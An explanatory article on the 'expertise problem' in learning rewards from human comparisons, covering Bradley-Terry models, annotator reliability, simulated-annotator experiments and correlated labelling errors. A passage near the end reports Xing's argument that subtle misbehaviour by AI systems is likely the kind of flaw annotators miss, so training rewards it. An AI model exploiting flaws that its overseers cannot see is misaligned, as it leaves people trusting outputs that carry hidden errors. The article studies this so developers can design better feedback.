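# The expertise problem in learning rewards from human feedback

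## How does a system learn a reward from human comparisons?

The expertise problem arises when developers train AI systems on human judgements. How reliable a judgement is depends on who makes it and what they are judging, but standard training methods treat all judgements as if they came from one source. The name comes from Daniels-Koch and Freedman's *The Expertise Problem* (2022).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a training method for tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good output. For example, no programmer can state in code what makes one summary better than another, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. RLHF converts many such choices into a numerical score, called a reward, and then trains a system to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on language models.

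### From pairs of outputs to a trained system

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out the procedure in a form that later work largely kept. The team, at OpenAI, wanted a language model to write short summaries of Reddit posts. They began with a model they had trained to imitate the posters' own summaries. For each post, they sampled summaries from this model and other sources and sent them in pairs to annotators, the people whose judgements serve as training data (also called labellers, crowdworkers or teachers). The annotator picked the better summary, a judgement known as a pairwise comparison. Most pairs went to a single annotator.

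The team then fitted a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns one number. They built it from the same language model by adding a layer that outputs this number. Fitting reduces a loss, which for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Here r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen summary scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below, so reducing the loss pushes the scores towards the annotator's order. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores predict annotators' choices fairly well, including the choices they would make between summaries that no annotator has seen.

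In the last step, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original behavior, partly because a reward model's scores are unreliable for outputs unlike its training data. Researchers can then collect comparisons of the new outputs and repeat the process. In their study, annotators preferred the trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation.

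Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that the researchers themselves judged to be good. They could not do enough comparisons themselves, so they hired annotators to judge in their place. They had reason to worry that the annotators' judgements would differ from their own, because annotators in an earlier OpenAI project had given high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor.

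In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked four to nine answers for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two replies at each turn.

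*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, known as DPO. It adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO makes the same assumption about how people choose, so unreliable comparisons affect it too.

### The Bradley-Terry model and β

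That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. People do not always pick the better output, so the model gives a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

In this formula, r is the intended reward, the score an output would get from a person who understood everything relevant to it. Nobody observes r directly, and the reward model estimates it from people's choices. Two outputs with equal reward each win half the time. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between two rewards affects how often each output wins, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

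To describe annotators who are more or less reliable, researchers multiply the difference by a number β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the reliability parameter, often called "rationality" in papers. (RLHF papers also use β for an unrelated quantity, the weight of the penalty on moving away from the starting model.) If A is better than B by one point, an annotator with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and an annotator with β = 0.2 only 55% of the time. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss. The table gives the chance of a correct choice for several combinations.

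| Gap in intended reward | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 99% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Under the formula, errors are most common when the two outputs are close in quality, which is plausible for people. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) write that this property probably explains why the formula has worked so well in practice.

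The table also shows that a rate of 55% can come from a poor annotator looking at a clear difference or from a decent annotator looking at a small one, because the formula contains only the product of β and the gap. We therefore cannot tell which is the case from one annotator's choices alone.

Since β is never negative, the chance of a correct choice never falls below one half. Under this model, an annotator may choose at random but cannot be misled into choosing the worse output more often than the better one. In practice, a fluent answer containing a mistake that most readers miss could easily mislead annotators in this way.

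### The single-annotator assumption

Standard RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons and leaves β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everyone. This assumes that all annotators share a single reward, so they would agree if none of them made mistakes. It also assumes that their errors have one fixed form, with the same β for every person and question and each error independent of the rest. Freedman and colleagues call this combination the single-teacher assumption. The expertise problem concerns these two assumptions, but the model can also fail in other ways. For example, people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, and no set of scores can reproduce such a cycle.

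If both assumptions held, unreliable annotators would do little more than increase the number of comparisons needed. For example, if every annotator had β = 0.2, the fitted gaps would shrink to a fifth of their proper size, but with enough comparisons the outputs would still be ranked in the correct order.

Shirali and colleagues have proved, as Freedman and colleagues report, that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of annotators with different values of β. Suppose half the annotators have β = 1 and half have β = 0.2, and four outputs, A, B, C and D, are each one point apart in intended reward, with A the highest. The pool prefers A to B 64% of the time, which the model translates into a gap of 0.58. Three such steps should put A 1.73 points above D. But the pool prefers A to D 80% of the time, which translates into a gap of only 1.38. No single set of scores fits both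 rates. In this example, the model still ranks the outputs correctly but gets the distances between them wrong. Those distances matter in training because the algorithm weighs gains in reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Disagreement between annotators and researchers gives some idea of how far real annotators depart from the assumption. Freedman and colleagues put it at 23% to 37% across three early RLHF papers, but only two of those papers report this comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and Bai and colleagues found agreement of about 63%. Ouyang and colleagues instead measured how often annotators agreed with one another, which was 72.6% of the time.

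Disagreement of this size is compatible with the single-annotator assumption. Two people who each choose correctly 73% of the time, and who err independently, will agree on only 61% of pairs. Members of a uniform crowd with β = 1, judging outputs one point apart, would therefore agree about as often as the crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic did. In the summarisation project, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, slightly less often than the annotators agreed with them, so the figures do not show that the researchers were right and the annotators wrong.

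In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Part of that spread comes from the difficulty of the comparisons, which the Bradley-Terry model already covers, but a model with one β can't represent differences in proficiency. Researchers who discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may be politeness, but it suggests that many of the original disagreements arose because one researcher had overlooked something they could see once a colleague mentioned it.

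In two projects, though, treating the annotators as one person seems to have been a tolerable simplification. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the unseen group and 72.4% accurate on the groups that had supplied the training data, so most of what they had learned carried over to other people. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed least with the rest, the reward model did not improve.

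Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit forums that the general public could understand, and Bai and colleagues argued for choosing tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible". Because both projects chose tasks that were easy to understand, their agreement rates are a poor guide to how well people can judge a legal brief or a proof.

The workforce has changed since these papers were published. Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers for help in training AI systems, according to Bloomberg reporting in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for such work. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes lawyers, doctors and people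 with PhDs who grade models' answers under contract. Comparisons are still part of the job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data-work platforms. Anthropic also states that its training data may include feedback from ordinary users.

### Experts, lay annotators and the causes of unreliable feedback

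An expert here is an annotator who has the knowledge a task requires, and a lay annotator is one who lacks it. A civil rights attorney is an expert when judging a brief about police searches but a lay annotator when judging a proof in number theory. This is why Daniels-Koch and Freedman let reliability vary with both the annotator and the question.

Lack of knowledge is one of several causes of unreliable feedback, which call for different remedies. A lay annotator may read two answers about a drug dose carefully and still be unable to tell which is dangerous. Paying the annotator more or asking for closer attention will do little to help. The developer has to find someone who knows the subject or supply the missing knowledge.

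Experts can be short of time too. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist on a contract for a leading AI lab whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay when a task ran over. This is one worker's account, but it shows how an expert can give judgements that make little use of their knowledge.

Annotators may also lack information that the judgement depends on. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, annotators judged answers to prompts that other people had written, and the researchers warned that annotators could misunderstand what a user meant. Annotators can't settle what the user meant with general knowledge or more time.

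Carelessness is an annotator's failure to use the knowledge, time and information they have. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which preceded the Reddit work, Ziegler and colleagues had workers answer quality-control questions and discarded the data of those who did badly. Such checks catch people who click at random, but they are less useful when a conscientious annotator passes the easy control questions and then faces a hard question.

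Two people who understand everything about a pair of outputs may also rank them differently because their values differ. In an example from Stiennon and colleagues, seven annotators split four to three over two summaries of a post about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary contained an inaccuracy, while the other was accurate but missed the point of the post. Calling either group unreliable seems wrong. β measures how closely a person follows a reward, so it cannot express a difference in which reward they follow.

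In real data, the causes of poor judgments are hard to tell apart. The crowdworkers of Bai and colleagues often preferred replies that contained dead web links. Checking a link takes no specialist knowledge, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain this. But the researchers had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking, and it is unclear whether they were hurried, careless or doing the job as they understood it. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 responses. The average agreement between one worker and the mean of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When the test's developers looked at cases where the crowdworkers and an AI judge differed, they tended to side with the AI. They suggested that the workers had perhaps known too little about the subject or spent too little time on it,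 but could not say which.

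## What is the expertise problem?

Daniels-Koch and Freedman, of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described the expertise problem in a short paper for a 2022 workshop on machine learning safety. To show that one person's reliability can vary, they pointed to OpenAI's summarisation project, which trained some annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN articles. They expected expertise to vary more, both between annotators and within one annotator, as developers applied RLHF to harder tasks. They mentioned nuclear engineering as a field where asking the wrong person could be dangerous.

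### Reliability that depends on the comparison

So far β has been one number per annotator. Daniels-Koch and Freedman replace it with a function, β(σ1, σ2), which takes the two outputs under comparison and returns the annotator's reliability on that pair. (In their notation σ1 and σ2 are outputs, and have nothing to do with the logistic function.) The chance that annotator i prefers the first output is then:

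P(σ1 preferred to σ2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βi(σ1, σ2)(r(σ1) − r(σ2))))

All annotators share the same reward r, but each has their own β function. In the paper, the outputs are trajectories, which record what a simulated robot did at each time step, and r is the sum of the rewards from those steps.

The learning algorithm has access only to the annotators' choices, not to r or the β functions. It has to decide which pairs to ask about and whom to ask, and it succeeds if the system it trains earns a high score on r. This is hard partly because it is circular. To find out who is reliable on a pair, we would like to know which output is better, which is what we were asking the annotators. Daniels-Koch and Freedman left estimating hidden reliability to later work and reported that their first attempts suggested it would be difficult.

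Later models have mostly been simpler. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe several models that give each annotator one β for all questions, and they call this restrictive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a separate β for each category of question, such as law or economics. They estimated these values from 42,306 comparisons in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, after sorting the people into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They also mistakenly list the 2022 paper among those that hold an annotator's reliability constant across contexts. The 2022 paper's β can differ for every pair, so it is more general than a β for each topic.

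### A medical answer with three parts

A medical example shows why it might matter that β depends on the pair and not just the topic. Suppose a patient writes that a screening test came back positive and asks how worried to be and what to do next. A good answer needs sound clinical advice, a correct probability and clear, considerate writing.

People tend to get the probability wrong. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 91% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive. But 89 of the 990 healthy people test positive too, so only 9 of the 98 people who test positive, or about 9%, have the disease.

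Suppose a doctor judges three pairs of answers to this patient, and the better answer in each pair scores one point higher. The values of β are invented.

- The first two answers differ only in the follow-up examination they recommend. The doctor knows this well, so β might be 5, and the doctor picks the better answer 99% of the time.
- The next two differ only in the probability. One answer puts the chance of disease at 90% and the other at 9%. If the doctor is weak in statistics, β might be 0.2, which gives a correct choice 55% of the time.
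- The last two contain the same facts, but one is easier for a frightened patient to follow. With β = 1 the doctor is right 73% of the time, and a good editor might do better.

The low value for statistics is realistic for many doctors. In earlier research that Lakhlifi and colleagues cite, clinicians answered this kind of question correctly 10% of the time when the figures were percentages and 46% of the time when they were counts of people. Lakhlifi and colleagues surveyed 898 medical students and clinicians on three statistical topics and found low accuracy and overconfidence, although respondents' confidence did help distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. *Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training* reports that only half the trainees could work out from the results of a ten-year trial whether a screening test had saved lives.

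All three pairs answer the same medical question, so a single β for "medicine" would average over them. A developer who relied on that β would send the doctor the statistical pair as readily as the clinical one.

Some direct evidence suggests that the value of expertise depends on which part of an answer is being judged. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five annotators with advanced degrees assess long AI-written reports on computer science questions. Annotators agreed with an AI judge on the relevance of the material 54.7% of the time when the questions were within their specialism, and 43.3% when the questions were only close to it. Depth of expertise made little difference to judgements of whether a report covered what it should or whether its citations supported its claims. However, five annotators is a small group, and agreement with an AI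 judge is an imperfect measure of correctness.

### Bell-shaped areas of competence

To run an experiment, Daniels-Koch and Freedman had to choose particular β functions. They used Gaussian, or bell-shaped, functions, which peak at the centre of an annotator's specialism and fall away in every direction:

β(σ1, σ2) = a · exp(−‖b([g(σ1), g(σ2)] − c)‖²)

The function g reduces a trajectory to one or more measurements, such as the robot's speed. The square brackets place the measurements of both trajectories side by side, and c is the pair on which the annotator is most reliable. The annotator's reliability at c is a, which is set to 1, and b controls how quickly reliability falls with distance from c.

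The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, presumably by mistake, since the text calls the functions Gaussian. As printed, the formula would make annotators least reliable at the centre of their specialism, and their reliability would increase without limit as they moved away from it.

Suppose four annotators specialise in clips of a robot moving at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and b is 1. The table gives each annotator's β for three comparisons.

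| Speeds in the two clips | Specialist in 0 | Specialist in 1 | Specialist in 2 | Specialist in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | under 0.001 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 0 and 3 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

On the last pair, no annotator has a β above 0.007. Even if one clip were better by ten points, the best of the four annotators would choose it only 52% of the time. Daniels-Koch and Freedman call these inter-domain questions, because they fall outside every annotator's domain. Choosing the right annotator doesn't help, so the algorithm has to avoid asking such questions.

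Speed is a somewhat unnatural example, because anyone can tell a stationary robot from a running one. Inter-domain questions are more plausible when assessing each output takes different knowledge. If one answer about back pain recommends surgery and the other recommends physiotherapy, a surgeon may be able to judge only the first and a physiotherapist only the second, so neither is well placed to say which is better.

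Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the widths so that, for any trajectory, at least one of the four annotators was reliable on comparisons between similar trajectories. An agent would learn the task almost perfectly if all its feedback were as reliable as that annotator's. If an agent failed, the cause would therefore be the choice of annotators or questions.

### The experiment

They tested PEBBLE, an algorithm that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) introduced to train simulated robots with fewer comparisons. The agent first explores without any reward, which produces varied clips worth comparing. The usual rounds of comparison, reward fitting and training follow. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all the agent's past experience so the agent can keep learning from it.

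The four annotators were simulated too. Daniels-Koch and Freedman built on *B-Pref*, a benchmark from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), who explained that human feedback is too slow for testing many algorithms and that nobody can look up a person's true reward function. With simulated annotators, researchers can write the reward function, generate choices from it, and measure how much of that reward the trained agent earns. Lee, Smith and colleagues had already found that PEBBLE learned well from correct choices but often did poorly when annotators could make mistakes.

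Both tasks came from the *DeepMind Control Suite* of Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), where an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each of 1,000 time steps, for a maximum score of 1,000. In cartpole balance, the agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright. In walker walk, it moves a two-legged figure forward while keeping its torso up.

The table gives the mean final score and standard deviation over five runs.

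| Who answers | How the algorithm picks questions | Cartpole balance | Walker walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random annotator | Disagreement | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most reliable annotator | Disagreement | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most reliable annotator | Similarity | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most reliable annotator | Hybrid | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The first two rows differ only in the choice of annotator. On walker walk, always asking the annotator with the highest β for the question raised the score by 631 points, nearly seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The evidence from cartpole is much weaker, because scores varied so much between runs that the 360-point gain is only about 1.7 standard errors. Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe the improvement as significant in both tasks, which seems too strong for cartpole.

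The other rows concern the choice of questions. PEBBLE's reward model is a group of neural networks, and disagreement sampling favours pairs of clips for which the networks predict different rewards. This is sensible if the annotator can answer, but the method does nothing to avoid inter-domain questions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore tried similarity sampling, which picks pairs of clips with similar measurements under g, because two similar clips probably fall within the same annotator's domain.

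The drawback is that two similar clips usually earn similar rewards, so even a good annotator's choice between them is close to a coin toss, and a correct answer reveals little about how either compares with very different clips. Liu and colleagues give a standard measure of how much a comparison reveals about the reward. With β included, it is β² × p(1 − p) × d², where p is the chance that the annotator picks the first clip and d is the difference between the clips' measurements. Suppose that the reward in the earlier example equals speed. A comparison of two clips at speed 1 reveals nothing because d is zero, even though one annotator has a β of 1. A comparison of speeds 0 and 3 scores only 0.0001 because β is tiny. A comparison of speeds 1 and 2 scores 0.033, about 320 times as much. A useful comparison therefore needs clips that differ and an annotator who can still judge them competently.

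Hybrid sampling is meant to find such questions by putting disagreement and distance on a common scale and picking pairs with high disagreement and a small distance. On cartpole, hybrid sampling kept its early gains, while similarity sampling gave an early boost that later faded. Daniels-Koch and Freedman thought the fading might be due to uninformative questions. But the final scores don't establish that either method helps. Hybrid sampling beat disagreement sampling by 38 points on cartpole and 49 on walker, and both differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

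The algorithm made its large gain on walker by identifying the most reliable annotator from the β functions that the researchers had written. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this is impossible with people, and present the result as a measure of what PEBBLE loses by treating everyone's feedback alike. Similarity and hybrid sampling also had an advantage because they used g, the same measurements along which the researchers had made expertise vary. A developer working with real doctors would not know in advance which features of an answer predict how well the doctors will judge it.

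We also can't treat the size of the loss as an estimate for human annotators, because no humans took part. It depends on how narrow the simulated specialisms were, and the researchers describe their settings as chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". They did not test whether random selection would have caught up if given more comparisons. It might have, since the simulated annotators' mistakes were random.

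The simulated annotators also shared a single reward, so there was always a correct answer for the most reliable one to give. There may be no such answer when the annotators are real experts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists who rated the same AI answers on mental health agreed poorly, with correlations between 0.087 and 0.295 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

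Random error also describes the doctor in the medical example poorly. Suppose answer A gains one point over answer B for better clinical advice, but loses three for giving the chance of disease as 90% instead of 9%. B is then better overall by two points. A doctor who doesn't notice the statistical mistake will judge the answers on their clinical advice, and with β = 1 for that part will choose A 73% of the time. No positive β applied to the total score can produce this result, because it would make the doctor choose B more often than A. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's general definition allows a negative β, which would cover this case, but their bell-shaped functions are always above zero, so the experiment included no annotator who was misled in this way. A second doctor who confuses the same two probabilities would probably choose A too.

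## Why do more labels not always correct non-expert errors?

More labels help when annotators are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently. If each annotator picks the better output 60% of the time, a majority of 5 picks it 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it requires voters to be competent and independent.

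Adding annotators makes a majority vote more reliable when their errors are independent and each annotator is more likely to be right than wrong. Doctors who all confuse the same two probabilities meet neither condition. If a shared error leaves each annotator with only a 40% chance of being right, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority of 101 annotators will be wrong about 98% of the time.

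Most sets of comparisons probably contain some misleading pairs among many ordinary ones. The last column of the table assumes annotators are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 40% on the rest.

| Annotators per pair | All pairs at 60% | All pairs at 40% | Mixture of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 64% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 73% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 82% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

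In the mixture, adding voters makes the majority's choices more accurate at first and then slightly less accurate, because the majority of a large group is almost certain to choose wrongly on the misleading pairs. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which each voter has less than an even chance of being right.

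Annotators can share an error without talking to each other. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List point out that jurors all see the same evidence, so their votes are not independent signs of guilt or innocence. Annotators who read the same persuasive but mistaken answer are in a similar position.

The clearest measurements of shared error come from AI models acting as judges, which developers also use to compare outputs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence followed from another. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

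Kohli summarised this with an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. Li, Yu and Li found only about two effective votes in a panel of 32 in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026). *JABER* (2026) describes a way of checking labels that allows for the possibility that judges who agree share a bias.

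People may do better. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing from human labels for the same items, and each panel was worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the reference answer was the majority of 100 human labels, so any mistake most people made counted as correct. The comparison therefore can't show how often large groups of people make the same mistake.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

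Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a model of how such errors arise. It uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that annotators choose the first output. Log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, 0.4 when it is 60% and −0.4 when it is 40%. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference in reward. Xing replaces this with:

log-odds = η + β × gap

The gap is the difference in intended reward. β is now a property of the comparison. It is high when the difference is easy to see and low when finding it takes effort. η is a default tendency to choose one of the outputs for reasons unrelated to the intended reward, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone.

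The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it, and β is the inverse of that effort. Xing presents the formula as a simplification motivated by the theory, not derived from it.

Suppose program A is two points better than program B because B has a security hole. Few annotators look closely enough to find it, so β is 0.2. Without any default, the log-odds are 0.4 and annotators choose A 60% of the time. If B comes with a more confident explanation that shifts the log-odds by −0.8, they choose A only 40% of the time. Collecting more labels would correct the errors in the first case, but in the second it would strengthen the evidence for the worse program.

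The model also separates two reasons why annotators might split almost evenly. The two outputs can be close in quality, as when the gap is 0.2 and β is 1, or the difference can be large but hard for annotators to see, as when the gap is 4 and β is 0.05. In both cases, the log-odds are 0.2, annotators choose the better output 55% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of 0.2.

This does little harm when the two outputs are close in quality, since it hardly matters which one the system learns to produce. But if one output has a serious flaw that labellers struggle to see, the fitted reward treats that flaw as trivial. Xing argues that subtle misbehaviour by AI systems is likely to be a flaw of this kind, and that near-even splits on safety questions therefore deserve suspicion.

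### When no score fits the comparisons

If β were the same for every comparison and there were no defaults, the fitted scores would be wrong only in their scale. When β varies, there may be no set of scores that fits.

Xing gives an exact test for whether any set of scores fits every comparison. Such scores exist if and only if the log-odds of choosing the first-named output add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. If the scores exist, each log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the total for this cycle is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is always zero.

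Data can fail this test even when the majorities form a consistent order. Suppose A is a correct proof in unfamiliar notation, B is a proof in ordinary notation with a small gap, and C is a proof in ordinary notation with an obvious mistake. Their intended rewards are 2, 1 and 0, respectively. Annotators can compare B with C fairly well, but to compare either with A, they have to work through the unfamiliar notation. There are no defaults in this example.

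| Pair | Gap | β | Log-odds | Better proof wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 73.1% |

The cycle adds up to 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.9, so no scores fit all three pairs. A developer can still run the usual training procedure, which finds the closest fit. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the scores are about 0.49 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C. The best proof, A, comes second even though every majority was correct. Xing gives an example with different numbers and the same result.

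The reversal happens because the fitting procedure matches each output's total number of wins. When every pair is compared equally often, it ranks the outputs by average win rate. B's is about 60%, because it clearly beats C, and A's is about 54%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also ranks outputs by average win rate, a rule called the Borda count in voting theory.

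More comparisons in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong scores. But the ranking depends partly on how often the developer asks about each pair. If the developer collected four times as many comparisons of A and B as of each other pair, A would come first.

Shirali and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using rewards they estimated for different political groups. For 20% of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change how the options ranked by average win rate. This happened because the groups disagreed, rather than because of limited attention, but the effect on the ranking is similar.

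In the proofs example, simply following the majority on each pair would give the right order. This method needs enough labels on every pair to establish a majority, but most pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' project had only one. It also fails when a default leads most labelers to choose the wrong option.

Passing the cycle test does not guarantee that the scores are right. If annotators give every confident answer the same bonus, the bonuses cancel around each cycle and the data fit perfectly, but the fitted reward includes the bonus.

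Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two AI models. The dataset had 57,477 votes on 64 models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In simulations where a single set of scores was correct, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% by chance and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty.

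This is good evidence that no single score per model explains the votes, but the misfit is small. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the result on the same pairs was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The result is also weak evidence about attention, because the votes combine many people and many questions, and a mixture of tastes could produce cycles too.

### Why the comparisons cannot settle it

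A developer cannot use the comparisons alone to estimate η, β and the gap separately and then remove the effects of attention, because the comparisons only reveal the total, η + β × gap. Xing proves that for any rewards and any non-negative values of β, some defaults reproduce the choices exactly.

For example, suppose someone claims that the proofs' true rewards are in reverse order, with C at 2, B at 1 and A at 0, and that β is 0.1 throughout. Defaults of 0.2 in favour of A over B, 0.4 in favour of A over C and 1.1 in favour of B over C would then produce the observed log-odds. This may be implausible, but it is consistent with the choices. If we ruled out defaults, we could infer the order of each compared pair but not the size of the gaps, because the choices would still depend only on the product of β and the gap.

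A larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind won't solve this. The developer needs an assumption or information from another source. For instance, showing two answers in random order largely removes a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for the more confident answer, because that answer sounds confident in either position.

Even without defaults, low attention makes labels expensive. Suppose we only want to know which of two outputs is better, and we know β and the size of the gap. Xing shows that the number of labels must be at least:

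4(1 − 2α)² / (β² × gap²)

Here α is the largest acceptable chance of a wrong answer. The squares appear because the average lead of the better output shrinks roughly in proportion to β, while random error in that average shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. If β is ten times smaller, the same accuracy therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels.

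For a reward gap of one point and a 5% chance of error, the lower bound is about 3 labels when β is 1 and 324 when β is 0.1. A simple majority vote needs more, about 11 labels in the first case and 1,080 in the second. When β is 0, the labels carry no information, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

When a near-even split comes from low attention, each label gives very little information about the reward, even though the uncertain answer often makes the pair look like a good one for developers to ask about again. Helping annotators see the difference could be far more useful than collecting more labels. If some change to the task raised β from 0.1 to 0.5 on a pair, one new label would give about as much information as 25 old ones.

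### Mixtures of annotators

So far each pair has had one β, but annotators differ too. Shirali and colleagues' proof that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent every mixture of annotators also applies when annotators give the outputs different scores. In the earlier example with two values of β, the fitted scores still ranked the outputs correctly, but they may not when a few annotators see something important that the rest miss. Suppose a fifth of the annotators are experts who notice a dangerous error in answer B and score A 5 points higher. The others miss the error and score B 0.6 points higher because it reads well. The experts choose A 99% of the time and the others 35%, so the pool chooses A 48% of the time. The fitted reward therefore favours B, although the average of the scores favours A by about half a point.

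A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much better it is. An expert who sees a gap of 5 points between two answers therefore has almost the same influence on the result as one who sees a gap of 50, since nobody can choose the better answer more than 100% of the time.

The same 48% would appear if everybody were nearly indifferent, with a slight preference for B, and anonymous labels would be identical in the two cases. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Rankings of three or more outputs contain more information, and Raheja and Pochhi report that such rankings are necessary for identifying hidden types of annotator from anonymous labels.

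The practical loss may be modest. Shirali and colleagues trained reward models based on Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, using data from three types of simulated user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on labels that all three types agreed on. However, every annotator can see length, so this experiment provides little evidence about errors that only experts notice.

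Knowing which labels came from the same person helps, and a later section covers how to estimate each annotator's reliability. But if every annotator in the pool misses the same error, the average reward won't penalize it either. When a task requires expertise, the average is a good target only if enough of the annotators understand the task.

### Response times and predictions about others

Because choices alone are ambiguous, some researchers have looked for other signals that are easy to collect, such as how long an annotator takes to choose. People usually decide faster when they see a large difference between the options.

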